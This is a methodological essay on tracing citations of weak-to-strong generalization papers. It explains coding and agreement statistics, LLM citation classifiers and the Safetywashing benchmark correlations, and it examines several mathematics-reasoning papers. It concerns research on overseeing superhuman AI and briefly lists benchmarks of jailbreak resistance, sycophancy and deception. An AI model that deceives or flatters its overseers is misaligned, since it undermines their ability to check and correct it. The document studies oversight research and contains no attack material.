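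The classification of *Generative Verifiers* depends on the rule for combining its citation contexts. Trišović and colleagues put a paper in the most technically demanding category that any of its citations reaches. Under a rule like this, *Generative Verifiers* counts as using Sun and colleagues' method. A coder who instead chose the citation function most relevant to the paper's main claim would label it a comparison. A trace should state its rule in advance and publish the labels for individual contexts so readers can apply a different rule.

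### How closely coders agree

If two people label the same citations separately, the share of labels on which they agree is easy to calculate but can mislead. When most citations are background, two coders who paid no attention and labelled nearly everything as background would still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

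If two coders judge whether each of 100 citations is method use, a kappa of 1 means that they agree on every citation, and a kappa of 0 means that they agree no more than chance would produce.

| | Coder B: use | Coder B: not use |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: use | 12 | 6 |
| Coder A: not use | 4 | 78 |

The two coders agreed on 90 of the 100 citations. Coder A chose "use" for 18 citations and coder B for 16. If they had assigned these totals at random, they would both have chosen "use" about 3% of the time (0.18 × 0.16) and both "not use" about 69% of the time (0.82 × 0.84). Expected agreement is about 72%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.65. In the table, at least one coder found method use in 22 citations, but both found it in only 12 of those.

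Real studies have found similar or somewhat higher kappa values. When two annotators working for Pandey and colleagues labelled the same 300 contexts, kappa was 0.715 for the individual categories and 0.782 when the categories were merged into generative, non-generative and uncertain. Merging helps with cases like the NVIDIA citation, because two coders who disagreed about whether it was motivation or method extension would still both have called it generative. But the merged label no longer distinguishes an inspiration from a borrowed procedure.

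Kappa becomes unstable when nearly all items belong to one category. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, three annotators agreed unanimously on 80% of the items in one dataset, yet kappa (in a version for more than two coders) was −0.07. Ten citations would produce this result if all three annotators gave eight of them the same label and one annotator dissented on each of the other two. Method use may be rare among citations of a seed paper, so a trace could easily have this problem. Publishing the full table of agreements and disagreements lets readers see whether a low kappa reflects real confusion or a lopsided sample.

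### What a small sample can support

Coding every citation of a popular paper by hand takes a long time, so most traces would use a random sample. Suppose coders settle their disagreements and conclude that 18 of 100 sampled citations are method use. The share among all citations is probably not exactly 18%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

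half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.18 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 12% to 27%. That is enough to report that method use is a minority of citations, but not whether it is nearer one in eight or one in four. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as much reading. With 72 uses in a sample of 400, the share is still 18%, but the interval shrinks to about 14% to 22%.

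A 2026 pilot on research norms shows how wide these intervals can be. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked 10 alignment papers for several good practices and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. For a count of zero, the upper end of the Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²), or 27.8% for 10 papers. More than a quarter of alignment papers could therefore cite such checks even though none in this small sample did. If a sample of 30 papers also had none, the upper end would be about 11%.

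Navaie's argument that even the upper bound shows the practice cannot be common goes somewhat too far, because a Wilson interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample. It does not account for an unrepresentative selection of papers or for coding mistakes, and only one person coded the pilot.

A separate audit by Navaie used a second coder. The two coders agreed on 83% of 24 scores, with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.79. But those scores came from only three papers and a different set of questions, so they are weak evidence of the pilot's accuracy. Navaie describes the pilot as indicative and plans a study of at least 30 papers with two coders.

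The same caution applies to tracing citations of seed papers. If someone reads 10 citations of Burns and colleagues and finds none that use the method, the true share of citations that do could still be around a quarter.

### Language models as coders

A language model can label thousands of citations in the time a person takes to read a few dozen. This nearly removes sampling error but introduces labeling errors. Researchers usually report accuracy on this task as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels in a category that are correct) with recall (the share of the true cases that it finds). A perfect score is 100, and lower scores indicate more errors, but a score of 68 doesn't mean that 32% of the labels are wrong.

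Koloveas and colleagues tested 12 open language models on the two standard datasets. Qwen 2.5, with 14 billion parameters, did best. They then fine-tuned it on labelled citations. The table compares its scores before and after fine-tuning with scores they collected from earlier papers.

| Classifier | SciCite (3 categories) | ACL-ARC (6 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Jurgens and colleagues, 2018 | not tested | 53.0 |
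| Cohan and colleagues, 2019 | 84.0 | 67.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, prompted only | 80.4 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned | 86.8 | 68.5 |
| Best earlier result | 89.5 | 76.5 |

Scores are much lower on ACL-ARC, the dataset that separates uses, extensions and motivations, but it is a weak test of those distinctions. *Leveraging GANs for citation intent classification* reports that only 72 of the dataset's 1,941 citations (4%) are labelled as extending the cited work, and that the test portion has 139 citations. If the test portion has the same mix as the whole, it includes about five extensions, which is too few to show much about how well a classifier would identify others.

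Models of the same size can differ widely in how well they identify why papers cite other work. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) tested two models with 8 billion parameters on this task. Qwen3 scored 0.56 on a version of F1 that weights all categories equally and has a maximum of 1, while Llama 3 scored 0.15, slightly below the 0.16 from random guessing.

These models are small, and larger current ones may well do better. But Trišović and colleagues used frontier language models and found that, without adjustment, the labels would have overstated the use of foundation models by 22% and their customization by 124%. Customization was much rarer than use, and a low rate of false positives inflates the count of a rare category more, because the false positives come from the many citations outside it. Counts of a rare kind of borrowing from a seed paper would be inflated in the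 same way.

If people have checked a sample of the model's labels, it is possible to correct the total. The correction needs two error measures. Sensitivity is the share of real uses that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other citations that it correctly leaves alone. The corrected share is:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and it flags 20% of citations as method use. The formula gives a true share of 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. Among 1,000 citations, about 143 would be real uses, and the classifier would flag 114 of them. It would also wrongly flag 86 of the other 857, so more than two in five of its 200 flags would be mistakes.

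The accuracy of the corrected share depends on how precisely the classifier's error rates were measured. If the 90% specificity came from checking 100 citations that were not uses, its Wilson interval would run from about 83% to 94%. The corrected share would be about 4% at the low end of that interval and about 19% at the high end. Labeling every citation of a seed paper with a classifier could therefore leave more uncertainty than having a person read 100 of them carefully. Checking more labels by hand would narrow the range, especially among the citations that people would not count as uses.

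The checked sample should also resemble the citations in the trace. Pandey and colleagues' classifier found 93% of the generative citations in a set of 1,202 hand-labelled citations, but only 63% of those it flagged were correct. It therefore flagged about 147 citations for every 100 that were generative. The set was built to contain extra generative citations. Ordinary citations include fewer of them, so the same error rates would make a larger share of the flags wrong.

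### Influential citations

Another approach is to look for the citations that mattered most to the citing paper, whatever their function. In 2015 Marco Valenzuela and colleagues developed a way to identify meaningful citations from the surrounding text. Semantic Scholar's count of "highly influential citations" grew from that work and appears beside each paper's total citation count. Dividing the influential count by the total gives an influential share, which is quick to calculate and better than the total alone. But a high share would not show whether the citing teams built on Sun and colleagues' verifiers or discussed them at length as a rival approach.

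People also disagree about which references matter most. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), annotators chose the four most important references in each paper, and language models were tested on picking the same four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 1.72 of them on average. Some of the mismatch came from the annotators, who later reported in about 21% of cases that they had overlooked at least one important reference. In about 32% of cases, they decided that the model's top choice belonged on their list. They had already seen the model's suggestions, which may have swayed them, so both figures are imperfect measures of human error.

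Pandey and colleagues asked researchers who had published in 57 journals which earlier works had shaped or inspired their papers, and received answers about 2,295 papers. Where the citing text was available, their classifier found a generative use for only 7.6% of the works the researchers named. The classifier had found most of the generative citations in the human-labelled set, so missed citations probably explain little of this low figure. Researchers apparently often cite the work that shaped their paper in the same words they would use for background.

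Background citations of the paper by Burns and colleagues may therefore include some from teams whose projects began with it. Function labels would put those teams in the same category as people who had read only the abstract. Someone conducting a trace could send the same question to the researchers behind a sample of citing papers, including some whose citations look like background. Their answers would also be imperfect, since people forget where ideas came from and some may prefer not to credit a competitor.

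## When a citing paper counts as capability research

A citing paper counts as capability research if its main claim is that a model performs general tasks better or more efficiently, whatever its reason for citing Burns and colleagues. General tasks are those that many users want done, such as mathematics, programming and answering questions. Anyone tracing citations should code motives separately, because the definition depends only on results. A paper can therefore count as capability research even if its title and abstract, which the 2026 conference tracker used to sort papers, mark it as safety research.

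"Main claim" leaves a good deal to the coder's judgement. Three simpler rules could replace it:

- Any-benchmark rule: the paper reports a score on a general benchmark.
- Headline rule: the paper's headline claim is a gain on a general benchmark.
- Best-system rule: the paper compares its result with the best earlier system, rather than with a supervised ceiling (the score of the same model trained on correct labels).

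### Three papers under the three rules

*Beyond Examples* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents HiAR-ICL, which guides a model's reasoning without training it further. It defines five kinds of reasoning step, such as splitting a problem into parts or revising earlier work. A search procedure tries sequences of these steps on 200 training problems, and the best sequences become templates called thought cards. For a new problem, the system picks the five cards that came from problems with a similar number of given conditions. The model writes solutions that follow those cards, a verifier scores them, and a vote among the top three decides the answer. With this method, the open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.6% on 500 MATH problems, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 77.2% without it. One subsection covers weak-to-strong generalization, where cards built by the weaker Llama 2 7B raised GPT-4o's score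 from 77.2% to 79.6%.

In the second paper, *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a strong model gets better answers by teaching a weaker one. GPT-4o wrote 256 solutions to each of 181 MATH problems. GPT-4o mini received each solution in its prompt as a worked example, then attempted three versions of the same problem with different numbers, three times each. A solution's score was the share of those nine attempts that were correct. Choosing the final answer by a vote weighted by these scores gave 175 correct answers (96.69%), compared with 166 for a majority vote over the same 256 solutions and 159 for a single answer.

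Supervision here came from both the smaller model and the correct answers, which were needed to mark its nine attempts at problems almost identical to the one being solved. When the researchers took the exam questions from the MATH training set instead, the method helped only on problems that closely resembled ones in that set.

*CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, August 2026) uses small models' mistakes to prompt a larger model. Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters attempted about 15,000 training problems. GPT-4o mini sorted their mistakes into types and wrote a short critique of each wrong solution. A larger Qwen model then received up to five of these critiques in its prompt, chosen to cover the small models' most common mistakes. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 84.0% on MATH with one answer per problem. A majority vote over five answers gave 83.2%.

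The table shows how the rules apply to all three papers. It splits the headline rule in two because "headline claim" could mean any claim in a paper's abstract of better performance, or only one that includes a score.

| Test | HiAR-ICL | Learning by Teaching | CritICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a general benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abstract claims better performance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abstract gives a benchmark score | Yes | No | No |
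| Headline comparison is with a leading rival system | Yes | No | No |
| Gives a supervised ceiling for its weak-to-strong result | No | No | No |

The number of capability papers is therefore three or one, depending on the rule. The any-benchmark rule is too loose to be very useful, since it also covers Sun and colleagues, who tested on MATH. If a seed paper and nearly all the papers that cite it fall into the same class, the classification cannot show whether work moved from safety into capability research.

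The best-system rule has the opposite fault, because it would miss a lot of capability research by excluding papers that compare methods on the same model. Ning and colleagues compare GPT-4o using their method with GPT-4o using other methods, and CritICL's main comparisons also keep the model fixed. This design makes sense for a paper about a method because it shows what the method adds. The rule is also worded as if every paper compares its results with either the best system or a ceiling. Two of these papers do neither, while Sun and colleagues do something close to both.

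HiAR-ICL passes the best-system rule, but its two headline scores come from different models using different methods, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. With the same method, GPT-4o scored 84.8%, well above Qwen2.5-7B's 80.6%. Qwen2.5-7B had already reached 76.4% with a plain vote over four answers, so the method added 4.2 points. The abstract also reports 62.5% against GPT-4o's 57.5% on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a difference of two problems on a 40-problem test.

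The looser version of the headline rule works best, provided that it specifies the baseline. A citing paper should count as a capability paper if it claims in its abstract or main results that a model does better on general tasks than it would with existing methods, or does as well with fewer resources. All three papers count, as does *Generative Verifiers*. Burns and colleagues' paper doesn't, because its main result is that a student beats its weak supervisor, and the student usually still does worse than the same model trained on correct labels.

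A capability paper can cite weak-to-strong research without using it. Ning and colleagues cite Burns and colleagues for a shared goal and describe their own work as another attempt at it. CritICL cites the same paper as background in its related-work section and notes that its own method differs by never training the strong model on weak labels. HiAR-ICL does not cite Burns and colleagues. It takes the idea from a 2024 paper by Yang, Ma and Liu, *Weak-to-strong reasoning*, so a trace that followed only direct citations of the seed papers would miss HiAR-ICL. None of these three capability papers clearly adopts a seed paper's method. A trace needs to record whether each paper is capability research and whether it uses the method, and then report how many papers meet both criteria.

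The weak-to-strong part of HiAR-ICL provides little evidence of a capability gain. Llama 2's cards raised Qwen2.5-14B from 76.2% to 80.0% on MATH, but in the paper's main results the same model also reached 80.0% with ordinary worked examples in its prompt.

### Counting scores

Counting the benchmark results in each paper could give a finer measure than yes or no, but the outcome depends heavily on the unit counted. The table below counts scores in each paper's main results table (for Ning and colleagues, the main mathematics table), excluding averages. Its middle row uses a list of 12 general benchmarks that *Safetywashing* chose to represent capability, including MATH, GSM8K and MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge).

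| Unit | HiAR-ICL | Learning by Teaching | CritICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Benchmarks on the list of 12 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Scores in the main table | 168 | 44 | 140 |

If each score gets one vote, Ning and colleagues' paper carries an eighth of the total weight instead of a third, mainly because its main table covers one benchmark, while CritICL's covers five and HiAR-ICL's covers six. Yet Ning and colleagues' gain over majority voting on MATH is much larger than CritICL's. Also, most of the scores are for baselines. HiAR-ICL reports 168 scores across seven models, four methods and six benchmarks, but only 42 are for its new method.

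A fixed list of benchmarks keeps coders from deciding case by case which ones are general, though any list has awkward omissions. The list of 12 leaves out GPQA, whose creators hoped it would allow realistic experiments on scalable oversight. HiAR-ICL and CritICL both use GPQA as an ordinary test of scientific reasoning. Coders would count different things depending on whether they saw it as an oversight benchmark or a science exam.

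Papers with many tests also have more chances of showing a gain that isn't there. If a method has no effect and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement, the chance of at least one false gain in k independent tests is 1 − 0.95^k. That is about 23% for five tests and 64% for 20.

CritICL's own significance tests show how much this can matter. Wu, He and colleagues compared the 72-billion-parameter model with the strongest baseline on each of five mathematics benchmarks. CritICL was ahead on four and behind on one, but only its 0.8-point gain on MATH was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.018. The differences on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) were 0.2 points in one year's edition and 0.1 in the next, each with a margin of error of more than seven points. The Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for running multiple tests, requires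 a p-value below 0.01 for five tests, so none of the four gains would be significant under it.

Coders should copy individual scores and calculate averages themselves, because a paper's reported averages can be inconsistent. CritICL reports an overall score of 59.2% for the 72-billion-parameter model in its results, but 53.2% in an appendix for the same five scores. The first figure averages two groups of benchmarks, so GSM8K and MATH together count for half. The second weights all five benchmarks equally. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the printed overall score is 49.8%, but averaging the two groups gives 48.9%.

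Counting each paper once is fairest for most purposes. The coder can also record one main result per paper, taken from the benchmark named in the abstract or, if the abstract names none, from the first benchmark on the fixed list that appears in the main results. The coder should compare that result with the strongest baseline that uses the same model. For HiAR-ICL, this rule replaces the advertised 3.4-point lead over GPT-4o with the 4.2-point gain over voting. The gain is 5.0 points for Ning and colleagues and 0.8 points for CritICL's larger model.

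### A statistical test for safety benchmarks

Coders could avoid some of these judgements if a statistic showed which benchmarks measure capability. *Safetywashing*, a study led by the Center for AI Safety, proposes a four-step method for producing such a statistic for benchmarks that researchers present as measures of safety.

1. Collect the scores of many models on capability benchmarks. The main analysis used 26 chat models and the 12 benchmarks mentioned above.
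2. Rescale each benchmark so that its average across models is 0 and its variance is 1. A benchmark with widely spread scores then has no more influence than one with closely bunched scores.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's value on this sum is its capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability score and by their results on a safety benchmark, with higher results meaning safer, and calculate how closely the two rankings match.

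The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. When no models tie, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models are in the same order on both lists, except that the third and fourth are swapped. Two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks, so a single number can stand in for those scores fairly well. Among the models listed in the paper's main text, that number ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

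| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
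| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. QuALITY and GPQA, the two benchmarks researchers use in scalable oversight experiments, both had higher correlations than that. On these tests, a more capable model will usually look better supervised, whether or not anyone has improved the supervision. On the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, more capable models tended to do worse.

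These figures come from models available by mid-2024. Several belong to the same families and share much of their training, so the 26 models provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety well, as the paper notes.

The method cannot classify weak-to-strong papers as safety or capability research when they measure success by mathematics accuracy. MATH and GSM8K are two of the 12 benchmarks behind the capability score, so a gain on either automatically raises that score. The correlation would be high whether a paper was about overseeing superhuman systems or selling a better mathematics tutor.

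A better choice of capability benchmarks wouldn't solve the problem either, because the correlation describes how a benchmark behaves across many models, while a weak-to-strong experiment usually changes the supervision of one model. For example, *Safetywashing* reports that the Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy), had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. But when researchers compare calibration techniques on a single model, the same score may well isolate calibration. PGR may have a similar advantage, since it holds the supervisor and the student's base model fixed.

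But within a single experiment, PGR is just accuracy on a different scale. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, every three points of extra accuracy add 0.1 to PGR. A capability team would be just as pleased with a higher PGR. The supervised ceiling is still worth recording because it shows whether the method beats ordinary training on correct labels, which mathematics datasets usually have.

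*Safetywashing* doubts that holding the model fixed will remain the norm. It cites research on image classifiers' robustness to corrupted pictures, where early work used measures that controlled for general ability but later work drifted towards measures that did not. It recommends building the control into the benchmark. For calibration, this means using root-mean-square calibration error, which removes the accuracy component of the Brier score and had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

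Test results can depend on capability even when the test doesn't require known correct answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictions in systems whose answers people cannot verify. They gave Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, pairs of positions that should have equal value, such as a board and its mirror image. When they rotated or reflected boards without pawns, the program's evaluations differed by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, for 20.2% of positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. With eight times as much search per position, which also makes the program stronger, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A paper that reported fewer contradictions could therefore be reporting better oversight, a stronger chess program, or both.

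### Asking the researchers

A different approach is to have researchers assess their own safety papers. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, provides a form for this called an X-Risk Sheet ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The paper's central test is whether a project improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. The paper also warns that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire.

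*The Expertise Problem* includes such a self-assessment, warning that better reward modelling might lead to later capability gains. An outside coder might not have thought of that route, and the researchers presumably knew their method's likely uses better than a reader of the abstract would.

However, the people answering have a stake in the answer. *Safetywashing* lists grant applications among the pressures that lead researchers to present capability work as safety work, and the same pressure would apply to a form that funders or reviewers might read. The guide also makes it fairly easy to claim a safety benefit, because it calls the requirement that every project reduce risk directly "simplistic" and accepts indirect contributions such as a better safety culture or cheaper safety features. This is reasonable advice for choosing research, since accidents in complex systems rarely have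 one cause, but it makes a coder's job difficult because researchers could claim an indirect benefit for almost any project and little evidence could contradict them.

Another weakness is that researchers fill in the form when they publish, before they know who will use the work. Fluri and colleagues could fairly have said that their chess tests only find errors and do not make any model more capable. But they also mention that many training methods already reward a model for giving consistent outputs on related inputs, so someone could later turn a consistency test into a training signal, which would make an honest "no" on the form wrong.

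The form is meant for safety research, which is its most serious limitation for a citation trace. HiAR-ICL's abstract and introduction present it as a way to improve reasoning and do not mention safety, so its researchers had no reason to fill in the form. Self-assessments would therefore be missing for many of the citing papers that matter most. They are more useful for the seed papers, where a trace can compare what the researchers expected with what later happened. For citing papers, two coders should judge the balance themselves and record the researchers' own statement separately.

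### Benchmarks and baselines go out of date

Coders should compare each paper with the best systems of its own date, because a gain on MATH in 2024 is little evidence about the frontier in 2026. A recent paper may also test older models. CritICL appeared in August 2026, but its target models were versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024. Its best MATH score, 84.0%, is close to the 84.8% that HiAR-ICL reported for GPT-4o on a smaller set of MATH problems. CritICL is still a capability paper, since it claims better and more efficient reasoning from a given model. But it doesn't show that weak-to-strong ideas improved the leading systems of 2026, which would require testing the method on those systems.

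The choice of comparison model also needs checking. HiAR-ICL's headline comparison is with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Wu, Feng and colleagues also mention OpenAI's o1, a later model built for long reasoning, as a reason for interest in methods like theirs. A coder who read only the abstract might assume GPT-4o was the best system available and record that HiAR-ICL beat the frontier. The best score at the time should come from a source outside the paper.

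Papers also change after their first posting. HiAR-ICL dates from 2024, but a later version cites work from May 2025, so part of its text is newer than 2024. Comparing a 2025 revision with 2024 systems would make its results look more advanced than they were. It is safest to code the first version. If only a later version is available, the comparison should use that version's date.

As scores approach 100%, gains in percentage points shrink even when a method works well. The share of errors removed is a useful second measure:

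share of errors removed = (new score − old score) / (100 − old score)

Ning and colleagues' method corrected a net nine of the 15 errors left by majority voting, or 60%. CritICL raised the MATH score from 83.2% to 84.0%, which removed about 5% of the remaining errors. On GSM8K, where its strongest baseline already scored 95.0%, a gain of 0.4 points removed 8%. That is a larger share than on MATH, but the gain was not statistically significant. The share of errors removed becomes unreliable near the top of a benchmark, where so few errors remain that a few lucky answers or mistakes in the answer key can change it substantially.

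For each capability paper, the coder should therefore record the version and its date, the release date of the strongest model tested, the best outside score on the main benchmark at that time, and the gain over the strongest baseline with the same model. These entries let readers separate papers that advanced the frontier from those that improved older or smaller models. Judging by the papers' main results, CritICL clearly belongs in the second group. HiAR-ICL's headline result does too, because it is for a 7-billion-parameter model. Ning and colleagues tested GPT-4o in the year of its release, so their result is the closest of the three to the frontier, but it covers only 181 problems and relies on answer keys for near-copies of each one.

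## Whether later papers keep the oversight purpose

Capability research is defined only by its results, so a capability paper can still serve the purpose Burns and colleagues had in mind. A paper keeps that purpose in its wording if the researchers say they want to supervise systems that people cannot check, and in its design if they run the kind of experiment that would help someone do it. A paper can do one without the other, so tracing the purpose means checking both.

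### Tests for wording and design

The wording test can be the same as for seed papers: the abstract or introduction must give the oversight problem as a reason for the work. Related-work sections don't count, because researchers use them to describe other people's aims. Impact statements, the short passages on social consequences that some conferences require, don't count either. The coder should also note whether the conclusion mentions the aim, since some papers no longer mention it by then.

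To pass the design test, a paper must report an experiment in which the student gets no reliable labels for the hard tasks. "Hard" means hard for the supervisor, which is a small model standing in for a person. The experiment must also include a ceiling model trained on correct labels, varied conditions to find where supervision stops working, or both. A ceiling should not be required of every paper, because it needs correct answers, and the most realistic experiments may not have them.

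| | Design kept | Design dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording kept** | Gives the oversight reason, withholds reliable labels, and has a ceiling or looks for failures | Gives the oversight reason, but trains on answer keys for hard tasks or only compares rival methods |
| **Wording dropped** | Gives no oversight reason, but withholds reliable labels and has a ceiling or looks for failures | Gives no oversight reason, and has neither a ceiling nor a search for failures |

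### From supervision to AGI in one paper

In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) asked whether a weak model could teach a stronger one to solve mathematics problems. They open the abstract with the difficulty of supervising models that exceed human abilities, and warn in the introduction that the usual methods "become inadequate as the capabilities of AI exceed those of their supervisors". In the conclusion they still mention supervision, but as a means of "advancing AGI and beyond". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people across most tasks.

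The training questions for the strong model, Llama 2 70B, came without solutions or answers. In the first stage, both models solved each question, and the strong model had four of the weak model's solutions in its prompt as examples. The researchers kept the questions on which both gave the same final answer and trained the strong model on those solutions. In the second stage, the strong model answered each question several times. If one answer came up often enough, the researchers treated it as correct and trained the model to prefer solutions that reached it.

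The weakest supervisor, Gemma 2B, solved 25.2% of GSM8K problems. Llama 2 70B scored 29.0% after ordinary training on all of Gemma's solutions, 56.0% after the first stage and 64.5% after the second. On the harder MATH problems, the student scored 10.0% after ordinary training, below Gemma's own 11.6%, a failure that matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a strong model this way. Yang and colleagues also trained a ceiling model on correct solutions, and their student beat it on the two hardest levels of MATH.

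The size of the supervisor's contribution is less clear. Without further training, Llama 2 70B scored 56.5% on GSM8K when its prompt contained four of Gemma's solutions, and 64.1% when the four were better chosen. The strong model evidently had most of the ability already, which fits the original argument that weak labels mainly indicate which task to perform.

The researchers also ran an experiment closer to the future problem, in which Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B on 6,020 questions from OlympicArena, a set of very hard olympiad-style problems. They had no solutions to these questions, so they couldn't train the larger model on correct solutions to establish a performance ceiling. The two-stage method scored 15.65% on 313 test questions, compared with 12.46% for ordinary training, a difference of ten questions.

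This paper passes both tests. It is also a capability paper, because its abstract claims better reasoning from Llama 2 70B. A paper can fit both classifications, so a trace should record both.

### Safety tasks with very small models

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) keep the oversight purpose in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*. They objected that earlier experiments used simple yes-or-no classification instead of tasks that matter for alignment. Their introduction repeats the example of a million lines of code, for which "it is impractical for humans to provide reliable supervision", and their conclusion describes better alignment "without extensive human supervision".

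The experiments are much more modest than this wording suggests. For the safety and legal tasks, GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium, both from 2019. The safety task was to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones, and the legal task was to decide whether a privacy policy excerpt was relevant to a question. Both are yes-or-no classification, the set-up that Ye and colleagues had criticized. Only the toxicity task went beyond classification, by having models continue a piece of text.

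The supervisor scored 0.725 on safety, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.181. Combining the votes of several weak supervisors raised the student's score to 0.754, which the researchers call a significant improvement. But the supervisor's score rose slightly more, to 0.731, so PGR fell to 0.174.

The paper reports the wrong PGR for toxicity, 0.373, which affects anyone copying PGR values into a trace. Average toxicity, where lower is better, was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. The formula therefore gives (0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259), or about 0.63. The reported 0.373 is the share of the gap that remained.

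The pilot passes both tests, since the student trained on weak labels and the researchers trained a ceiling model. It isn't a capability paper, because sorting unsafe prompts and avoiding toxic text are not general tasks. But the pilot adds only a little evidence about overseeing stronger systems, because people can easily judge these tasks themselves and the gap between the two models is small.

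### A mathematics gain under a superalignment heading

A paper that reports a large benchmark gain can also open with oversight language. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) begins with "the central problem of superalignment" and calls for strong models to behave "without unsafe behaviors such as deception". Its experiments measure accuracy on GSM8K and MATH and do not test for deception.

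Their method starts with the weak model attempting each question ten times. It keeps the questions on which enough attempts agree and trains the strong model on those answers. The improved strong model then tries the discarded questions, and its most consistent answers are added to the training data. On GSM8K, Llama 3 70B scored 81.5% with this method, up from 75.2% with ordinary training on the weak model's answers. PGR rose from about 7% to 120.5%. Those figures imply that the weak model scored about 74.8% and that Llama 3 70B would score about 80.4% if trained on correct answers, slightly less than it scored with this method.

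The 120.5% result is weaker evidence about oversight than it looks, because it was the highest across several filtering thresholds. Someone supervising a superhuman system would have no correct answers to show which threshold was best.

The study also found that stricter filtering made the remaining labels more accurate but discarded hard questions. On MATH's five-level scale, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the student got worse once filtering passed a certain point. This finding is directly useful for oversight because a human supervisor who kept only the labels they felt sure of could face the same trade-off. Shi and colleagues' paper passes both tests because of this finding as well as its ceiling, and its mathematics gain also makes it capability research.

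### Looking for the point where weak supervision fails

The clearest example of a surviving design is *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its abstract opens with the unexplored role of pretraining and does not mention the oversight problem. In the introduction, Yao, Wang and colleagues ask "how can we reliably supervise AI systems" that may be much more capable than their overseers. They call pretraining "fundamentally necessary" in the conclusion but discuss supervision of superhuman systems only afterward, in the impact statement.

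Their theory represents a model and the truth as two directions in a *d*-dimensional space. When *d* is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the truth. In this setting, a student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to *d*. The theory treats pretraining as a search for the dominant direction in unlabelled data. If that direction is close enough to the truth, weak labels can bring the student closer still.

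For a student that starts close enough, the expected squared distance from the truth after *T* training steps is at most:

(1 − δμ/d)^T × D₀ + [1 − (1 − δμ/d)^T] × D∞

D∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

The full bound has one more term, which vanishes as *d* grows. D₀ reflects the starting distance, δ sets the step size, G measures random noise, μ measures the pull towards the truth and φ is an upper limit on the supervisor's bias. As training continues, the bound depends less on D₀ and more on D∞. Smaller steps reduce the noise part of D∞, but they don't remove the part caused by the supervisor, which quadruples if φ doubles.

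Yao and colleagues then tested real models, using 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved during pretraining. Models with about a billion parameters supervised them on predicting which chatbot answers people would find more harmless or helpful. Roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia showed essentially no weak-to-strong generalization. Later versions improved and then levelled off. This suggests that weak labels cannot make up for a concept the strong model has not yet learned.

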